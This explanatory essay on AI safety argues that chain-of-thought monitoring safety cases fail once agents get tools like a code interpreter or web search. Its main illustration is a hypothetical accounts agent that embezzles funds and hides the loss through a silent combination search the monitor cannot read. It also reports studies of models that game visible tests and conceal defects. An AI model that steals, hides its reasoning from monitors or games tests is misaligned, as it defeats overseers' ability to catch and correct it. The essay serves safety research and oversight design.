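Developers have mostly relied on inability arguments, which get harder to make as models improve. Schulz therefore considers how chain-of-thought monitoring could support other kinds of safety case. Monitoring during deployment could be part of a control case. If testers read the chains of thought before release and find no sign of bad aims, that could support a trustworthiness case.

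Because chains of thought often leave things out, Schulz builds the argument in two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't cause the catastrophe.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work towards the catastrophe, the monitor catches it.

Part 1 relies on the model needing written reasoning. Schulz expects that a model couldn't build a bioweapon or escape from a server "in a single forward pass". But an agent that writes no reasoning still gets more than one pass, because it can send a tool call, read the result and send another, with an outside program computing between calls.

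The test that Schulz proposes for part 1 bans reasoning in both the chain of thought and the answer. It gives the model filler tokens to compute in and trains it on the tasks so that it can't easily hide what it can do. One permitted answer format is code without comments, but no step of the test runs the code and returns the output to the model. The tasks come from standard tests of dangerous capabilities, some of which may include tools, but the other suggested formats, such as a single letter or a few tokens, would rule out most tool calls.

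Schulz also mentions having models use more tools in place of free-form reasoning, because this could make it harder to hide messages in the text. That might strengthen part 2, but it weakens part 1. The roadmap allows for exceptions by requiring a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that involves no monitorable reasoning, and tools add many such routes.

### An accounts agent before and after an interpreter

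Suppose an agent keeps the delivery company's accounts, and the worry is that it will send money to an outsider and hide the loss. If €1,274 is missing, the agent can hide it by marking as refunded a set of genuine customer payments that add up to exactly that amount, such as €312, €455 and €507. With 40 payments to choose from, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the developer first tests the model without tools. When the model can't write any reasoning, it never hides the loss in 300 attempts. When it can, it succeeds 180 times, and the monitor catches 176 of those because the reasoning contains sums such as "312 + 455 + 507 = 1,274, which covers the gap". These results support both parts of the safety case reasonably well.

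The company then adds a Python interpreter so that the agent can draw monthly charts. The agent can now run a short program that tries combinations until one adds up to 1,274. It hides the loss in 270 of 300 attempts without writing any reasoning, so part 1 is false. The model and its opaque serial depth (the longest computation it can do without a readable step) haven't changed, so a developer who repeated the original test would get the same reassuring result.

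The program is in the tool log, but honest bookkeepers run the same search to find which invoices a customer's payment covers. A monitor would have to notice that the total matches a missing sum.

Web search could invalidate a similar safety case. If the hard part were working out which entries the auditor checks, the agent could skip that reasoning by finding the audit firm's published sampling rules.

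### Restating part 1 for an agent

For an agent with tools, part 1 has to make a longer claim:

- With all its deployed tools, permissions and retries, the agent can't cause the harm unless it writes out reasoning.
- It also can't act on the monitored property, such as an aim to conceal a theft, unless it works on that property in text.
- Both statements have held in tests since the last change to the model, its tools or its permissions.

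The tools-only condition of the four-condition experiment tests the first of these claims. The claim about the monitored property needs separate evidence, because an agent may have to write out a calculation and still decide what to use it for without writing that down. The bare accounts model's reasoning revealed what it was doing only because the number it had to reach was the missing sum.

Retesting could take a lot of work, since ten tools can form 1,023 combinations. A developer would probably test the full set and a few smaller ones. Testing only the full set may not be enough, since Cheng and colleagues found that merely offering Python made two models less accurate. An agent that can install packages can also give itself new tools, so its developer has to test what the environment permits instead of what the tool list contains.

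The number of attempts matters too. Three hundred failures in a row can't rule out a success rate just under 1%, and an agent with that rate would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. It takes about 30,000 failures in a row to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. For severe harms, a developer may do better to show that the agent also fails at much easier versions of the task.

### Reading the log, limiting tools and asking for reasons

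If an agent fails the longer version of part 1, the developer can try to rebuild the case on the tool log. It then becomes an ordinary control case, which depends on the monitor recognising harmful actions. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* says OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents read all reasoning, messages, tool calls and outputs, and covered about 99.9% of traffic. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort, so the company paid for a second capable model to read nearly everything. Reviews finished within 30 minutes of the end of a session, which is too late to stop a transfer of money. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, where unusual tools are probably most common.

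Experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagree about whether monitoring and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm. A footnote in Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) gives a good reason to keep reading both reasoning and actions. An agent can plan carefully how to make its actions look innocent if nobody reads its reasoning, and it needs little planning to misbehave openly if nobody reads its actions.

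**Limiting the tools** is the only one of these responses that can make written reasoning necessary again. If the accounts agent has a calculator instead of an interpreter, it has to choose the combinations of payments itself. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires, first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Limiting the tools also makes the agent slower and less useful for honest work, so customers will press to get them back. The limit also has to cover substitutes such as database queries, which can search for combinations too, and few companies would run an accounts agent without a database.

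A developer could also require the agent to state its purpose before each call. At 25 tokens each, 300 statements would add only 7,500 tokens. They would help a monitor find honest mistakes and give it claims to check against the records. But the call doesn't depend on the statement, so the agent could write "matching payments to an outstanding total", which is true of both the honest search and the dishonest one. When Esakkiraja and colleagues induced tool calls, their models invented reasons for them. If the developer rewarded statements that a monitor approved, training could teach the agent to write better excuses.

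An idea that Schulz credits to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo could make an agent rely more on stating its purpose. Different models would write different parts of the reasoning, and Schulz suggests freezing some of them so that they can't learn a private code. For tools, the agent could describe in words what it wants, and a frozen model could write the program. The agent would then have to describe what it wants clearly to get a useful result. It still wouldn't have to explain why it wanted payments that add up to €1,274. The company would also have to pay for a second model, and the two models might misunderstand each other.

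### Training models to write informative reasoning

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a way to make models write more useful reasoning without telling them what a monitor is looking for. The method aims to increase the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which is how much the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about what the model will do, once the reader has seen the prompt.

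The training works by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. For an output *o* that followed chain of thought *z*, the reward is:

reward = [ln *p*(*o* given *z*) − ln(average *p*(*o*) across all the chains)] / length of *o*

Suppose a model writes four chains of thought, and one of them leads to the single-token output "refuse". The probability of that output is 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If "refuse" were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because the text would contain no information about the output.

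The training also caps the reward so that the top quarter of chains of thought in each group score equally, which focuses the training on the less informative ones. It limits how much the output may change for a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving its words new, private meanings.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues applied this to models that other training had made harder to monitor. One was a coding model that had learned to pass the visible tests with wrong code and hide this from a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and conceal its reasons.

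| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solutions that only passed the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Share of those that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | Defects the model denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Share of denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The coding monitor's false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Longer text doesn't explain the gain, because a model rewarded simply for writing more wrote about as much, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its wrong solutions. Still, the monitor missed more than 60% of the trained model's remaining cheats.

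In a third test, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 24%. The method also helped with a model whose monitorability had not been reduced. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe answers and on unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, even though the model's chains of thought got shorter.

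These results are good evidence that developers can train a model to write down its reasoning more often, but this training doesn't make it necessary for the model to do so. An accounts agent trained this way could still run its search without writing down any reasoning, and further training might weaken the habit. A developer could therefore claim that the agent usually reveals what it is doing, but not that it has to.

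The method may also work less well for tool calls. If the output is a program that searches for €1,274, a chain of thought that describes the program predicts it very well, even without mentioning the theft. The researchers checked for a simpler version of this problem, in which the model copies its answer into its reasoning, and found that removing the copies hardly changed the results. They leave agents that take many steps to future work, because sampling and scoring alternatives requires increasing amounts of computation.

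### What developers would have to disclose

Outsiders can check a claim about necessity only if the developer publishes the right evidence. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for monitoring to work, beginning with the condition that the chain of thought exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. For each condition they choose something to disclose:

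- access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture
- how easily people can read the text
- how faithful the text is, on several kinds of test
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much the chain of thought improves detection over actions alone

The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, called for access to the chain of thought but not to the architecture. The later version added architecture because a model might keep writing text while doing more of its reasoning in its inner layers. None of its 21 candidate disclosures or listed failures concerns tools. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fully disclosed the improvement over monitoring actions alone and partly disclosed the other four items. A developer could get full marks on all five without reporting whether its agent still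 needs to reason in text once it has a code interpreter.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also assumes a model without tools. Its January 2026 issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability states that standard architectures can't reason at length without a chain of thought. It recommends that companies publish monitorability tests, avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, prefer architectures that need text for serial reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. The accounts agent's developer could follow all four recommendations and still give the agent the interpreter. The brief doesn't recommend publishing raw chains of thought, because public scrutiny might push companies to tidy them up.

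Redwood Research asks companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to have outsiders verify it. Companies could instead, or also, measure how much a new design raises ability without a chain of thought compared with overall ability. Redwood also wants outside experts to review monitorability evidence about every six months, and companies to publish how they trade performance against monitorability. Opaque serial depth doesn't capture the effect of adding an interpreter, but a company could measure ability without a chain of thought while tools are switched on.

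*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK institute, drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode. The recommendation that fits tools best is in a summary of the report, where Taylor writes that developers should state which properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". The accounts agent's safety case expired this way when the company installed Python. The report also recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour.

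| Proposal | Disclosure closest to the problem | What it would need to add for tools |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and Bearman | Access to the chain of thought and architecture | A necessity test with deployed tools |
| Frontier Model Forum | Published monitorability tests | Tests of whole agents |
| Redwood Research | Ability without a chain of thought | The same measurement with tools on |
| *Loss of Oversight* | The properties that safety claims rely on | An explicit entry for tools and permissions |

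The additions would fit in a few lines of a system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model. For the accounts agent, they would list its tools and permissions, its success rate without written reasoning, the number of calls and retries allowed, and the date of the test. Some companies may object that a public list of tools helps attackers. They could give the details to an outside evaluator and publish only the result and the date. Customers who add their own tools would have to repeat the test, and many can't see the raw chain of thought or switch it off.
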